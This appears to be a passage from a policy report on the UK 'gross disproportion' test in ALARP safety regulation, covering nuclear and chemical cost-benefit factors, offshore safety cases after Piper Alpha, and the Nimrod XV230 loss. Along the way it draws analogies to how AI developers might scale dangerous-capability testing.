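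The owner deducted the damage to its plant from the cost, but counted evacuation and clean-up as part of the benefit. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for hazardous installations, draws the same line. It compares the net sacrifice, after deducting gains such as lower plant replacement costs, with the benefits of reducing the risk, such as lives saved and lower costs for the emergency services. The choice of side matters because the factor multiplies only the benefit. If the owner had counted the £100,000 of plant damage as a benefit, the ratio would have been £450,000 ÷ £200,000, or 2.25, and a factor of 3 would have required the system. Generally, moving a saving from the cost side to the benefit side raises the spending ceiling by the saving times the factor minus one. The rule therefore gives extra weight to harm to other people, but not to the owner's own losses.

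In the example so far, a pound in year 20 counts the same as a pound today. HSE recommends discounting costs at 3.5% a year, because people prefer to pay later. It discounts health and safety benefits at about 1.5%, because people value safety more as they get richer. With these rates, the benefit falls to about £86,000 and the saving on plant damage to about £71,000. The ratio therefore rises from 3.5 to 4.4, which doesn't change the answers in the table.

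The estimate of the explosion's likelihood matters more. If the owner's engineers put it at 1 in 30,000 a year instead of 1 in 10,000, the benefit without discounting drops to about £33,000 and the ratio rises to 12.5, so the owner could refuse the system even at a factor of 10. HSE says that dutyholders should test their results by varying their assumptions, particularly if they are using the analysis to argue that nothing more is reasonably practicable. Doing so here would show that a threefold disagreement about the probability can outweigh the choice between Locke's lowest and highest factors.

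### Which costs count

An owner can count the cost of buying, installing, running and maintaining a safety measure, and of training people to use it. The owner can also count lost production. If a power station has to shut down for two weeks to fit a new part, ONR accepts the lost profit as a cost. If the station fits the part during an eight-week shutdown that was already planned, and the work extends it to nine weeks, only the extra week counts.

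Owners have an incentive to make safety look expensive, and HSE acknowledged in 1992 that regulators partly depend on the industry for cost estimates, which "may well be exaggerated". It suggested seeking independent specialist advice. HSE's 2001 framework also limits owners to counting only the costs necessary to achieve the reduction in risk. If a standard alarm would be enough, for example, the owner cannot use the price of a deluxe one to argue that installing an alarm is too expensive.

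The owner must also deduct savings it will actually make, such as those from reduced damage, fewer lost working days and lower unit costs. It doesn't have to deduct gains that depend on the market or are hard to estimate, such as profits from selling extra output or a better commercial reputation. Lower insurance premiums usually don't count either, unless the insurer ties the discount directly to the measure.

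The cost of a safety measure can be hard to isolate. A stronger pipe makes an accident less likely, but it also breaks down less often, and the owner might have bought it for that reason alone. In 1992, HSE dealt with this by estimating the commercial benefit and subtracting it from the cost, though it admitted that the cost of a particular safety measure often cannot be separated from general investment. AI developers have a similar problem, because the engineering work that draws out a model's hacking ability may also help the company sell the model as a coding assistant. Under HSE's approach, the developer would deduct that commercial gain before arguing that the work costs too much.

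HSE ignores the owner's ability to pay in order to treat competitors fairly. If ability to pay counted, two identical neighbouring plants could have different safety duties because one had richer shareholders, and a struggling company could undercut a healthy one by running a more dangerous plant, leaving the people nearby to face the larger risk. In its 1992 document, HSE went further for the most serious risks, saying that an employer must meet certain basic standards even if they put it out of business. ONR allows one small qualification, which is that practical limits on what a dutyholder can do at once may sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble" of a measure.

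### What the factor might be for

HSE and ONR explain the factor mainly by citing *Edwards* and later cases. These cases may justify some bias towards safety, but they cannot explain why the factor should be 10 rather than 4, or why it should rise with the risk. The regulators' documents contain several other reasons that might explain this, and each would produce a different factor.

People seem more averse to one accident that kills a hundred people than to a hundred accidents that kill one person each. HSE thought this was partly because large accidents also disrupt whole districts and raise questions about who was responsible and whether the authorities can be trusted. If this aversion is the reason for the disproportion factor, the factor should depend on how many people one accident could kill. HSE does tell dutyholders in its principles to consider the scale of a major accident. But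 Locke's figures depend on who is at risk and how high the risk is, so a high risk to a single neighbour would also get a factor of 10.

HSE has also been inconsistent about whether many deaths at once deserve extra weight. One study of dangerous goods transport, which HSE described in the 1992 document, set its limits so that an accident killing ten times as many people had to be ten times less likely. The expected number of deaths at the limit was therefore the same for large and small accidents, which gave large accidents no extra weight.

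Uncertainty gives a better argument for a large factor. ONR points out that severe but infrequent accidents leave little history to learn from, so estimates of their likelihood are poor. A multiplier can correct for this, because errors in small probabilities tend to be lopsided. Suppose an engineer estimates the chance of an accident at 1 in 100,000 a year, and thinks the true figure is as likely to be above that as below, with a 5% chance that it is more than ten times higher. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as statisticians often assume, the average of all the possibilities is about 2.7 times the engineer's estimate. An analyst who used that estimate would undervalue every precaution by that factor. If there were a 5% chance that the true figure was more than 30 times higher, the average would be about 8.5 times the estimate, close to Locke's 10.

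If the disproportion factor is meant to allow for uncertainty, it should be larger where the risk is poorly understood, not simply where the risk is higher. A badly understood risk of 1 in a million might need a much larger correction than a well-understood risk of 1 in 10,000. The usual scale instead gives the smallest factor to the lowest estimates, including those that are low because somebody overlooked something.

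By 1992 designers were putting computers into reactor protection systems, and HSE worried about hidden faults in the software, since nobody could test a program on every possible combination of inputs. HSE refused to accept any claim that a computer system would fail less often than about once in 10,000 demands, and it required a simpler system as a backup, instead of raising the disproportion factor for software. An AI regulator could impose a similar floor on a developer's estimate of the chance that it has missed a dangerous capability. The developer would then need better testing to justify a lower figure.

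Fairness may be another reason for a factor. HSE's document gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people who live just below it while people further away share the benefits. Cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses but ignores who gets which. A factor above 1 gives more protection to people who bear the risk but get little of the benefit. On this reasoning, the factor should be higher for neighbours than for workers, who at least receive wages. Locke's figures follow this pattern at high risks but not at low ones, where the public gets a factor of 2 and workers can get up to 3. If fairness were the main reason, the factor should also fall when a company compensates its neighbours. HSE noted that the French state power company gave people near its nuclear stations cheaper electricity and paid towards local amenities, but it did not suggest a lower factor for a company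 that did the same.

These reasons all apply to a reactor near a town, because an accident could kill many people, its probability is uncertain, and the neighbours gain little more from the electricity than anyone else. That may be why one rough number seemed adequate at the Sizewell inquiry. A single number is less useful when the reasons don't all apply, such as for a familiar, well-measured danger to a few well-paid workers.

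### The economists' complaint

Conventional cost-benefit analysis has no place for a disproportion factor. It approves a safety improvement only if the cost is no greater than the benefit, as Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) observe in *ALARP*, which tries to resolve the apparent conflict between this rule and the ALARP principle. If preventing a death is valued at £1 million, a factor of 10 can require a company to spend £10 million to save one statistical life. The same money spent on roads at £1 million per death prevented would save ten, which should trouble anyone who cares only about the number of deaths.

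The objection is strongest when one organisation controls both budgets. A government could spend £10 million on road safety instead of reactor safety, but a private company that saves £10 million by refusing a precaution will probably give it to shareholders or put it into the business, which doesn't make roads safer.

The £1 million came from the Department of Transport, which in the late 1980s had proposed £500,000 per life for road schemes. HSE recorded that the Department chose a figure at the very bottom of the range in research on what people would pay, because it did not want to move too far from its previous figure. HSE treated the later, uprated version as a minimum for other kinds of accident. Part of the disproportion factor may therefore make up for a starting value that was too low, but the published guidance does not separate that part from the rest.

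Double counting is a more serious criticism. An analyst can allow for the same worry several times, and each allowance multiplies the others. Suppose an accident at a nuclear plant could cause cancers among people living nearby. The engineers cautiously put its probability at three times their best guess. The analyst doubles the value of preventing each death because people dread cancer, then applies a factor of 10 because the risk to the public is high. The owner's spending ceiling is now 60 times what a plain cost-benefit analysis would give, though nobody chose that total. HSE said some of its own published accident estimates might err on the side of caution by a factor of up to ten. Using ten instead of three in this example would raise the total to 200.

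The disproportion factor can also overlap with willingness to pay. HSE reported research showing that people will pay more for a given reduction in risk when they start from a higher risk. If the value of preventing a fatality already rises for this reason, a disproportion factor that also rises with the risk counts the same effect twice. In principle, an analyst can avoid double counting by using a best estimate of the probability, stating which concerns the value of preventing a fatality already covers, and using the factor only for the rest. But HSE tells dutyholders both to make suitably cautious assumptions and to apply gross disproportion, without explaining how far one should reduce the other.

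Some critics would value benefits differently. The risk researcher Philip Thomas has developed the J-value, which divides a precaution's cost by the most that would be worth spending on the life expectancy it adds. A J-value above 1 means that the precaution costs too much. For radiation, this approach can give very different results. HSE estimated that a death from radiation-induced cancer typically shortens life by about 15 years, because it comes late, while an immediate accidental death shortens it by about 35. Counting only years of life, preventing the cancer death is worth 15/35, or 43%, as much as preventing the accidental death, whereas under HSE's 2001 convention it is worth 200% as much. Counting years makes the comparison explicit but leaves out dread, which HSE thought people would pay to avoid.

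ALARP and monetary cost-benefit analysis are closer in regulators' daily work than they first appear. Ale, Hartford and Slater, in *ALARP and CBA all in the same game* (2015), note that the two seem to be at opposite extremes of decision-making, with ALARP at the qualitative and holistic end. But for many decisions, HSE expects only a simple comparison of costs and benefits. Its nuclear inspectors reported in 1992 that they had so far found only limited use for quantified analysis when judging new designs, because they could not estimate the probabilities of the worst accidents accurately enough. They also tended to raise problems for the designer to solve rather than order a particular fix, so there was often no separate measure to put a price on.

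In 1992 HSE answered the charge that the factors are arbitrary by arguing that the cost of further safety usually rises in jumps. A plant might be able to add one backup pump for twice the value of the harm it prevents, while the next improvement would mean rebuilding the reactor hall at 500 times the value. Any factor from 2 to 500 gives the same answer, so it hardly matters whether Locke should have said 8 or 12. HSE admitted that where costs rise smoothly, its framework does not give enough information to say where the spending should stop. The cost of capability testing often rises smoothly, since another hundred attempts at a task cost about as much as the last hundred. A regulator that applied the rule to AI would therefore have to defend its choice of factor more carefully than the nuclear inspectors had to.

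## Piper Alpha: the rule in offshore safety cases

At about 9.55 p.m. on 6 July 1988, gas leaking from a pump exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Three more explosions followed as the pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to other platforms burst. Within two hours, 167 people were dead, according to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*. They were 165 of the 226 people on board and two men on a rescue vessel, according to FABIG, an industry group concerned with fires and explosions. Some survivors jumped 175 feet from the helicopter deck into the sea.

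The government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry. He concluded that the night shift had started the pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. It is much harder to write a regulation that makes each shift tell the next what it has taken apart than one that requires a valve.

Cullen's report of November 1990 recommended replacing the existing offshore rules. The government told Parliament that he wanted regulations that mainly set goals rather than prescribe measures, though some detailed rules would remain (Hansard, 1990). Operators would have to audit their own safety management regularly, and the regulator would check those audits. In 1991 responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy to HSE. Woolfson (1993), in *Five years later, they are still in peril on the sea*, wrote that the oil majors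 had until then run the industry "virtually on their own terms".

Emergency shutdown valves illustrate the difference between the two kinds of rule. In 1989 the Department of Energy required operators to fit these valves to their pipelines. The requirement was a sensible response to a known danger, but an operator could obey it, and every rule like it, without asking what else might go wrong on its own platform. Cullen's scheme required operators to ask that question and show the regulator their answers.

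### Permission to operate

Under regulations made in 1992, the operator of each offshore installation had to send HSE a safety case showing that its safety management was adequate and that it had reduced the risk of major accidents to as low as reasonably practicable. After a transitional period ended on 30 November 1995, no installation could legally operate without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

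HSE challenged operators' safety cases before accepting them. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (HSE, 1995) reports that by March 1995 HSE's assessors had raised 13 issues that an operator had to resolve before acceptance, and another 575 that might prevent it. In a sample of these issues, about 45% concerned engineering and 40% concerned hazard analysis and risk assessment. Operators' responses included fitting new equipment, redoing analyses and improving the fire protection of escape routes.

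Acceptance of a safety case means that HSE has found a reasoned argument for health and safety in the document. It "does not mean that the installation is safe", as HSE explains in *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*. HSE can even accept a case that reveals a breach of the law, provided that the case includes a plan to put it right.

The government has replaced the regulations twice. The 2005 version dropped the explicit requirement to demonstrate that major accident risks were ALARP. Operators instead had to show that they would comply with health and safety law, which contains the same duty, and HSE said it expected no lower standard. The 2015 version implemented an EU directive and extended the scheme to environmental harm. It covers the open sea, while the 2005 regulations still apply to internal waters such as estuaries, according to HSE's *A guide to the Offshore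 Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2006). Some operators and inspectors later thought the 2015 changes had brought only minimal improvements.

An offshore operator needs permission before anyone starts work, so it has to make its ALARP argument in advance, to an assessor who can send it back, whereas the Coal Board in *Edwards* first had to justify itself after a man had died. A similar permission scheme for AI would require a developer to explain, before releasing a model, why it had stopped testing.

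### From a list of hazards to a price per life

The demonstration begins with a search for everything that could cause a major accident. In *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, the 2006 edition of its assessment criteria, the regulator HSE expects a structured search that covers combinations of events, such as a gas leak followed by a failure to isolate the leaking equipment. Operators may ask how each part of a process could deviate from its design, or how each component could fail. HSE also expects them to consult the workforce.

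The operator then estimates how likely each accident is and what it would do. HSE warns against two ways of making a risk look smaller than it is. One is to divide it into so many parts that each seems trivial. The other is to average it over a whole year on a platform that people rarely visit. If workers spend only 20 days a year there, their risk per calendar year is about an eighteenth of what it would be if they stayed all year, so HSE prefers to measure risk per year of occupation.

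Next, the operator must meet relevant good practice or provide something equivalent, and then list what more it could do. HSE prefers measures that remove a hazard, such as not storing a dangerous gas on the platform, followed by measures that prevent an accident, detect it, control it and limit its consequences.

Cost-benefit analysis comes in at this point, if the operator needs it at all. For each further measure, the analyst works out the implied cost of averting a fatality:

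implied cost = net cost of the measure ÷ statistical deaths it would prevent.

The analyst compares the result with a limit, which is the value of preventing a fatality multiplied by a disproportion factor. This is the same test nuclear regulators use, rearranged to give a cost per life saved.

The order in which an operator considers its options can change the result. Suppose the limit is £15 million per death prevented. A simple alarm costs £0.5 million and would prevent 0.1 statistical deaths. A better protection system costs £3 million and would prevent 0.25. If the operator considers the better system first, it costs £12 million per death prevented, so the operator must install it. But if the operator installs the alarm first, the better system would prevent only another 0.15 deaths. That comes to £20 million per death prevented, which is over the limit, so the operator doesn't have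 to install it.

*Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), from the industry's trade association, Oil & Gas UK, acknowledges this problem and suggests considering other factors, such as how certain each reduction in risk is. HSE's guidance for hazardous installations, since withdrawn, was stricter. It told inspectors to compare every option, and every combination of options, with the same starting point, and not to accept a less protective option because it was much cheaper. A similar rule would matter for AI because a developer that has already run a cheap benchmark can always argue that a study with human participants would add little.

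### Why the offshore factor starts at six

In its 2006 principles, HSE valued preventing a death at £1 million and reported that the offshore industry typically used a limit of around £6 million. That is a factor of 6, which HSE considered the minimum for cost-benefit analysis offshore. It left operators to apply a higher factor where appropriate, for example to a very novel design.

The people at risk on a platform are workers, and the usual starting point for workers in the nuclear industry is a factor of no more than 3. HSE gave a higher factor of 6 for offshore work because one accident can kill many people and because the estimates in the analysis are uncertain. HSE did not say how much each reason contributes to the 6, so it is unclear how far the factor should fall for a well-understood hazard that could kill only one person.

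The offshore figure is also a minimum, whereas the ordinary factor rises with the level of risk. Operators therefore gain less from a low estimate of the risk. An operator that halves its estimate still halves the calculated benefit of a precaution, but it doesn't also get a smaller factor.

Onshore, where a burst pipeline threatens the public, UKOPA recommends a factor of 10 unless a company has already established its own factor. It also updates HSE's £1 million for inflation, to about £2.5 million in 2025 prices. With that value, the minimum offshore factor gives a limit of £15 million per death prevented.

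A hypothetical platform has 20 years left to run. Its engineers estimate a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a major fire at the riser, the pipe that brings gas up from the seabed. They think the fire would kill 20 people. A valve on the seabed could cut off the gas and save 15 of them. The valve would cost £1.5 million to fit and maintain, after deducting the operator's savings.

Over 20 years the valve would prevent 20 × 15 ÷ 2,000 = 0.15 statistical deaths, so the implied cost of averting a fatality is £10 million. With a factor of 3, the limit would be £7.5 million, so the operator could refuse to fit the valve. With the offshore minimum of 6, the limit is £15 million, so the operator must fit it.

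Fitting a valve on the seabed may also endanger the divers who do it, and Oil & Gas UK warns operators not to overlook people put at risk this way. If the job carried a 1 in 100 chance of killing a diver, the valve would prevent a net 0.14 deaths and the implied cost per death prevented would rise to £10.7 million, but the operator would still have to fit it.

The estimated chance of a fire matters more, as it did for the chemical plant. At 1 in 4,000 a year, the implied cost doubles to £20 million and the operator can leave the valve out. HSE acknowledges that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the operator can justify leaving out a precaution on the numbers, but good practice or engineering judgement calls for it, the operator has to explain the difference in detail.

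### How much analysis is enough

A full quantified risk assessment (QRA) takes specialists a long time, and most decisions on a platform don't warrant one. Cullen recommended the technique, and the 1992 regulations required it. Even then, *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (1992), by Pape, the HSE official in charge of offshore safety analysis, discussed QRA's uncertainties and how to handle them. The 2005 regulations dropped the specific requirement, and operators now choose their own methods and have to explain the choice.

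Oil & Gas UK sorts decisions into three types, though it treats them as points on a continuum:

| Type | Typical situation | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | Familiar work and well-understood risks | Mostly good practice |
| B | Some novelty or uncertainty, or unclear good practice | Good practice and engineering risk assessment |
| C | Unproven technology, disagreement among experts or strong outside concern | Good practice, detailed risk assessment and a precautionary approach |

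One of its cases concerns the pressure safety valves on a platform, of which there may be hundreds. Their failure rates vary almost a hundredfold with the fluid they handle, but the published code gives only a range of one to six years for maintenance intervals. A full study of each valve would be absurd. Instead, the operator worked out the longest interval for each valve at which the remaining risk was too small to justify spending £100 on reducing it. It then shortened the interval for valves with a poor record, and did not lengthen it for those with no record.

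Another operator had to decide whether to put an isolation valve on a new pipeline from a well 8 km away. Good practice didn't settle the matter, because some similar North Sea pipelines had a valve and others didn't. The operator modelled a fire and found that the flames might reach the underside of the workers' refuge and the nearby lifeboats. That justified a full quantified assessment and a cost-benefit analysis, which showed that the valve was reasonably practicable. Oil & Gas UK thinks a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, would have been too crude to justify leaving the valve out.

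So the operator spent more on analysis as it learned more about what was at stake. It relied on things it could see early on, such as how bad the worst case would be and whether good practice was clear, and did not try to calculate whether the cost of the next study was grossly disproportionate to what the study might reveal. An AI developer could scale its elicitation in the same way, without first guessing the probability that its model has a hidden ability.

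For type C decisions, the disproportion factor matters less. If the analysis remains inconclusive, Oil & Gas UK tells operators to replace uncertain estimates with cautious assumptions. They may then have to take a precaution whose cost looks grossly disproportionate, because they cannot show with enough certainty that the risk is ALARP without it. They should consider the worst case that could really happen, but not hypothetical hazards for which there is no evidence.

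Testing a new AI model for dangerous capabilities looks more like type C than type A, and the offshore approach offers an alternative to endless testing. If engineers can build a platform to withstand the largest possible explosion, they do not need to work out how often such an explosion would occur. Similarly, a developer that protected its model as though it had the dangerous capability would have less need to find out whether it did. But the safeguards may cost far more than the tests, and some, such as not releasing the model, would also deprive people of its benefits.

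### Reverse ALARP

Fifteen years later, the valve on the invented platform has seized. A repair would cost £1 million, and the platform has five years left. In that time a working valve would prevent 5 × 15 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0375 statistical deaths, so the implied cost of averting a fatality is nearly £27 million. That is above the £15 million limit, so the operator proposes to leave the valve broken.

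The industry calls this reverse ALARP, and Oil & Gas UK does not accept it. The operator must still follow good practice, and Oil & Gas UK reasons that repairing the valve must be good practice because the operator fitted it in the first place. HSE similarly described relaxing precautions as exceptional. HSE might allow it if new evidence showed that a substance was far less toxic than people had thought, or if many fewer people were now at risk.

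An operator can remove a safety measure only if the hazard has fallen. On one unmanned platform in Oil & Gas UK's guidance, the wells had come to produce more water and less gas, and the operator had taken some equipment out of use. Parts of the system that sprayed water on fires were protecting areas where there was little left to burn, so the operator could remove those parts after a careful assessment. A shorter remaining life for the platform would not have been a good enough reason, because the people still on it would have faced the same danger each day.

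The ban has awkward results. Two otherwise identical platforms, each with five years left, could have different duties because one operator had fitted a valve and the other hadn't. Operators might also hesitate to try an unusually good precaution if they could never stop paying for it. The claim that anything an operator once installed must be good practice is also hard to reconcile with HSE's view that a high standard doesn't become good practice merely because a few firms adopt it.

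The ban is still a useful protection against operators choosing calculations that give the answer they want. Every ageing platform has a short remaining life, so without the ban its operator could make the same argument about one precaution after another while the equipment wore out. Oil & Gas UK also warns that generic failure rates are unlikely to represent the real risk on ageing equipment with known defects, so the calculation may be least reliable when the operator most wants to use it.

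An AI developer might want to drop an expensive hacking test because its last three models had passed. Under a rule like the offshore one, the developer would have to show that the hazard had changed or that another test gave the same assurance. Passes by three weaker models would not show either of these things for a stronger model.

### Whether it worked

The most direct figures come from HSE's 1995 evaluation. Its staff used the risk estimates in 13 safety cases to calculate the expected number of deaths before and after the improvements operators had planned. The total fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. Before the regulations came in, HSE had thought a 90% reduction was possible over time.

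The reduction in deaths was calculated, though, and some of the work was still to be done. The companies that produced the estimates needed HSE to accept their safety cases, so they had a reason to show a substantial improvement. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and the other ten installations together for only about half a death a year. This may mean that the regime directed money to the worst places, but it is weak evidence of a large improvement across the industry.

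Counting actual deaths is also unreliable, because disasters are rare. If one like Piper Alpha happened about once every 30 years on average, there would be a 72% chance of getting through a decade without one, even if safety had not improved. A single disaster can also outweigh ordinary accidents in the figures, and *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, an academic critique of the regime, found that major disasters had raised the North Sea's fatality statistics. Leaks of oil and gas would be a better measure of the danger of fire, because they are much more common than disasters and a fire like Piper Alpha's cannot start without one. HSE's evaluation did not analyse leaks, and left accident statistics for a possible later study.

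In 2006 the head of HSE's offshore division, Taf Powell, wrote of "substantial improvements" in managing offshore risks and a corresponding fall in incidents. He believed the 1992 regulations had played a significant part. But operators had seen what happened on Piper Alpha and had begun altering their platforms before the regulations existed. Other new laws, better technology and ordinary business pressures also gave them reasons to change.

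Researchers at Aberdeen University, hired by HSE, surveyed 21 companies to try to separate these influences. Nine companies said that the regulations had directly affected their safety management systems. Of the other twelve, ten named the Cullen report as the main influence. Some people in the industry complained that the regulations got credit for improvements that companies had made on their own. HSE replied that companies had probably made some of those improvements because they knew the regulations were coming, which is plausible but hard to check.

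The cost was easier to estimate. The researchers attributed about £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion of spending up to the end of 1995 to the safety case regulations, out of £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion spent in response to Piper Alpha and the Cullen report. HSE had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion by 2006, much of it from fewer everyday accidents. In 1995 the companies could quantify only a small financial benefit, though all of them said there were others.

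None of this tests the gross disproportion rule itself, because the safety case regime also brought in a new regulator, compulsory hazard searches and the threat of refusing permission to operate. HSE had no comparable group of platforms with a disproportion factor of 3 instead of 6, so the improvement could have come almost entirely from making companies look for hazards and deal with the obvious ones.

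Of the 1,102 workers who returned a questionnaire, 72% said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks. But almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, which is nearly the opposite of what Cullen intended.

The critics mostly objected to how the regime worked in practice. *Offshore Safety Management Systems* called the regulations a major step in the right direction, but listed problems including a bias towards technology, managers' behaviour and the difficulties of quantified risk assessment. Industry sceptics thought companies had produced a lot of paperwork without making anyone safer. HSE answered that companies did the work properly because they knew an assessor would examine the case. One manager told the researchers that the regulations had "forced us to go back to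 first principles".

Companies often outsourced only one part of a safety case, the quantified risk assessment, usually because they lacked the expertise or staff to do it themselves. Their managers were then poorly placed to question the numbers. Outsourcing caused more trouble later, when the safety case for a military aircraft, the Nimrod, missed the hazard that destroyed it.

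## Nimrod XV230: how much effort to spend looking for hazards

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of the Royal Air Force, was on a routine mission over Helmand in Afghanistan. After it refuelled in mid-air, escaped fuel touched a hot air pipe in the lower fuselage and caught fire. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no fire suppression system. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

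A military Board of Inquiry worked out the likely physical causes. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, then investigated the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He had no statutory powers, worked in Ministry of Defence premises and had some staff on loan from the ministry. But Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought the review's conclusions and its naming of individuals left no doubt about his independence.

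The RAF had a safety case for the Nimrod, completed the year before. The people responsible had not understood the danger from the pipe, so they never compared the cost of protecting it with the benefit, which the gross disproportion test requires.

### Four years of looking

Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases for the Nimrod, and the ministry's Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2017) later said in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the manufacturer's work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds.

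For that money, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot pipe, was in both groups. According to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the review's executive summary, the company deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the company's reports. The ministry's team then graded the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

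The safety case also contained plain mistakes about the aircraft, which the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists as a warning to others:

| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| The area around the pipe had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
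| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 the operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

A leak a fortnight is 26 a year. At the estimated rate of one leak per million hours, the fleet would have had to fly 26 million hours a year to have that many, equivalent to about 3,000 aircraft flying nonstop. The comparison is rough, because the estimate may have been for a single coupling and each aircraft had many. Still, a mechanic could have told the analysts that couplings leaked, and a crew member could have told them when the pipe was hot. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

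A rule that only measured effort might have passed this work, because the analysts put plenty of time and money into it. But they studied old design documents instead of consulting the people who knew the aircraft.

Sources also disagree somewhat about what kind of fault the analysts should have been looking for. In his speech, Haddon-Cave called the loss "a pure technical failure". The Military Aviation Authority, drawing on his review, considers it at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft failed. The fuel most probably came from a valve that released the excess when a tank overfilled, then ran back along the outside of the fuselage and re-entered through the joints, near the pipe. The valve and the pipe both worked as designed.

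An analyst who checked how each part could break, one at a time, would have missed this. Testers can make a similar mistake with an AI model if they check one skill at a time. A model that can both find a weakness in a server and write convincing emails may be more dangerous than testers would conclude from either result alone.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought the whole exercise was undermined by a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In his view, this led everyone involved to treat the safety case as paperwork.

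Thirty years without an accident can rule out, with 95% confidence, only accidents more frequent than one every ten years, because even at that rate there is about a 5% chance of getting through 30 years without one. The aircraft had also changed in that time. British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989, which left only 16 years of relevant experience by 2005. With the same confidence, those years could rule out only accidents more frequent than about one every five years. The RAF had also been flying the Nimrods harder since the late 1990s, and the aircraft were getting old. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

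AI developers have much shorter records. Two years without a known attack using a company's models is very weak evidence about the risk from a new model with better tools, and no evidence about whether there were attacks that nobody traced to a model.

The assumption also distorted the grading of hazards. The leader of the ministry's Nimrod team later said that they had graded the possible explosion "improbable" and that a higher grade would have warranted further action, Army Technology reported. So because the team had estimated a low risk, it did not do the work that could have shown the estimate was wrong.

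The same problem can arise under the ministry's later guidance. MOD's *Journey to ALARP*, a set of training slides, tells staff to make the level of analysis proportionate to the risk. It also suggests disproportion factors that fall with the class of risk, from 10 for the worst class to 6, 4, 2 and 1. In its worked example, an accident that would kill two people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and the equipment has 20 years left. At £2 million per death, the expected harm is £80,000. If the risk is in the second-highest class, the factor is 6 and the ministry should be willing to spend up to £480,000 to remove the risk.

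Now suppose an analyst wrongly puts the chance at 1 in 100,000. The expected harm falls to £800. If the lower estimate also moves the risk into the lowest class, the factor drops to 1 and the budget is £800, which is 600 times smaller and barely enough to pay someone to check the estimate.

It seems better to base the effort spent looking for hazards on what the analyst can know beforehand, such as how bad the worst credible accident would be and how little anyone has examined it. Fuel beside a 400-degree pipe in an inaccessible part of a crewed aircraft would then have justified a thorough investigation, regardless of the number in the hazard log. Offshore operators already do something similar when they choose a method of risk assessment.

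### "Risk cases"

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases, but to change who wrote them and what they were for. He recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write them in-house instead of handing the job to industry, and that front-line operators and maintainers have a major role. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case covering its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. He also recommended an independent airworthiness authority. (He had many complaints about the length and cost of safety cases too, which critics of nuclear regulation have since repeated.)

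In the Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", because people who set out to show that something is safe tend to find that it is. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York had suggested a similar change, arguing that a safety case should claim that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe. The Military Aviation Authority still calls them safety cases and defines one as an argument that a system is safe for a given use.

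Kelly's advice about skills is probably more useful than the change of name. He pointed out that a safety case needs one person who can build the argument and another who can attack it, and that organisations often forget the second. QinetiQ was supposed to fill the second role for the Nimrod. Outside testers can fill it for an AI developer only if they have the time, access and inclination to prove the company wrong.

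### Does "reasonably practicable" limit the search?

A dutyholder must remove a hazard unless the cost is grossly disproportionate, but the wording of the law doesn't clearly apply the same test to how hard the dutyholder must look for hazards.

Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* is the closest the Act comes to a duty to search for hazards. It requires a manufacturer to do the "necessary research" to discover risks, and to remove them "so far as is reasonably practicable". Grammatically, that qualifier limits only the duty to remove risks.

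Suppose a manufacturer could spend £300,000 on a study with a 1% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise cause £10 million of harm. The expected benefit is £100,000, a third of the cost. With a disproportion factor of 2, the manufacturer could refuse to do the study. If the duty to discover has no such limit, the manufacturer cannot rely on this calculation and has to argue that the study was not "necessary".

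On a narrow reading, research is "necessary" only if it could lead to a precaution that the manufacturer would have to take. Cost then still matters indirectly, because research would not be necessary if it could only find faults that nobody could reasonably be expected to fix. The separate duty to test, in section 6(1)(b), works a little like this. It requires "such testing and examination as may be necessary" to perform the duty to make the article safe, and that duty is itself limited to what is reasonably practicable.

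But finding a risk is useful even when the manufacturer can't remove it, because users can then be careful. Section 6(1)(c) requires suppliers to take the steps necessary to give users adequate information about safe use. It doesn't mention reasonable practicability, although the next paragraph, on updating that information when a serious risk comes to light, does. This suggests the drafters chose deliberately where to include the phrase.

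The ministry's training slides rank "shall" in general as an absolute duty, stricter than "practicable" and "reasonably practicable". They also state that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be used to argue against a statutory duty. The slides have no legal authority, but the ranking is conventional.

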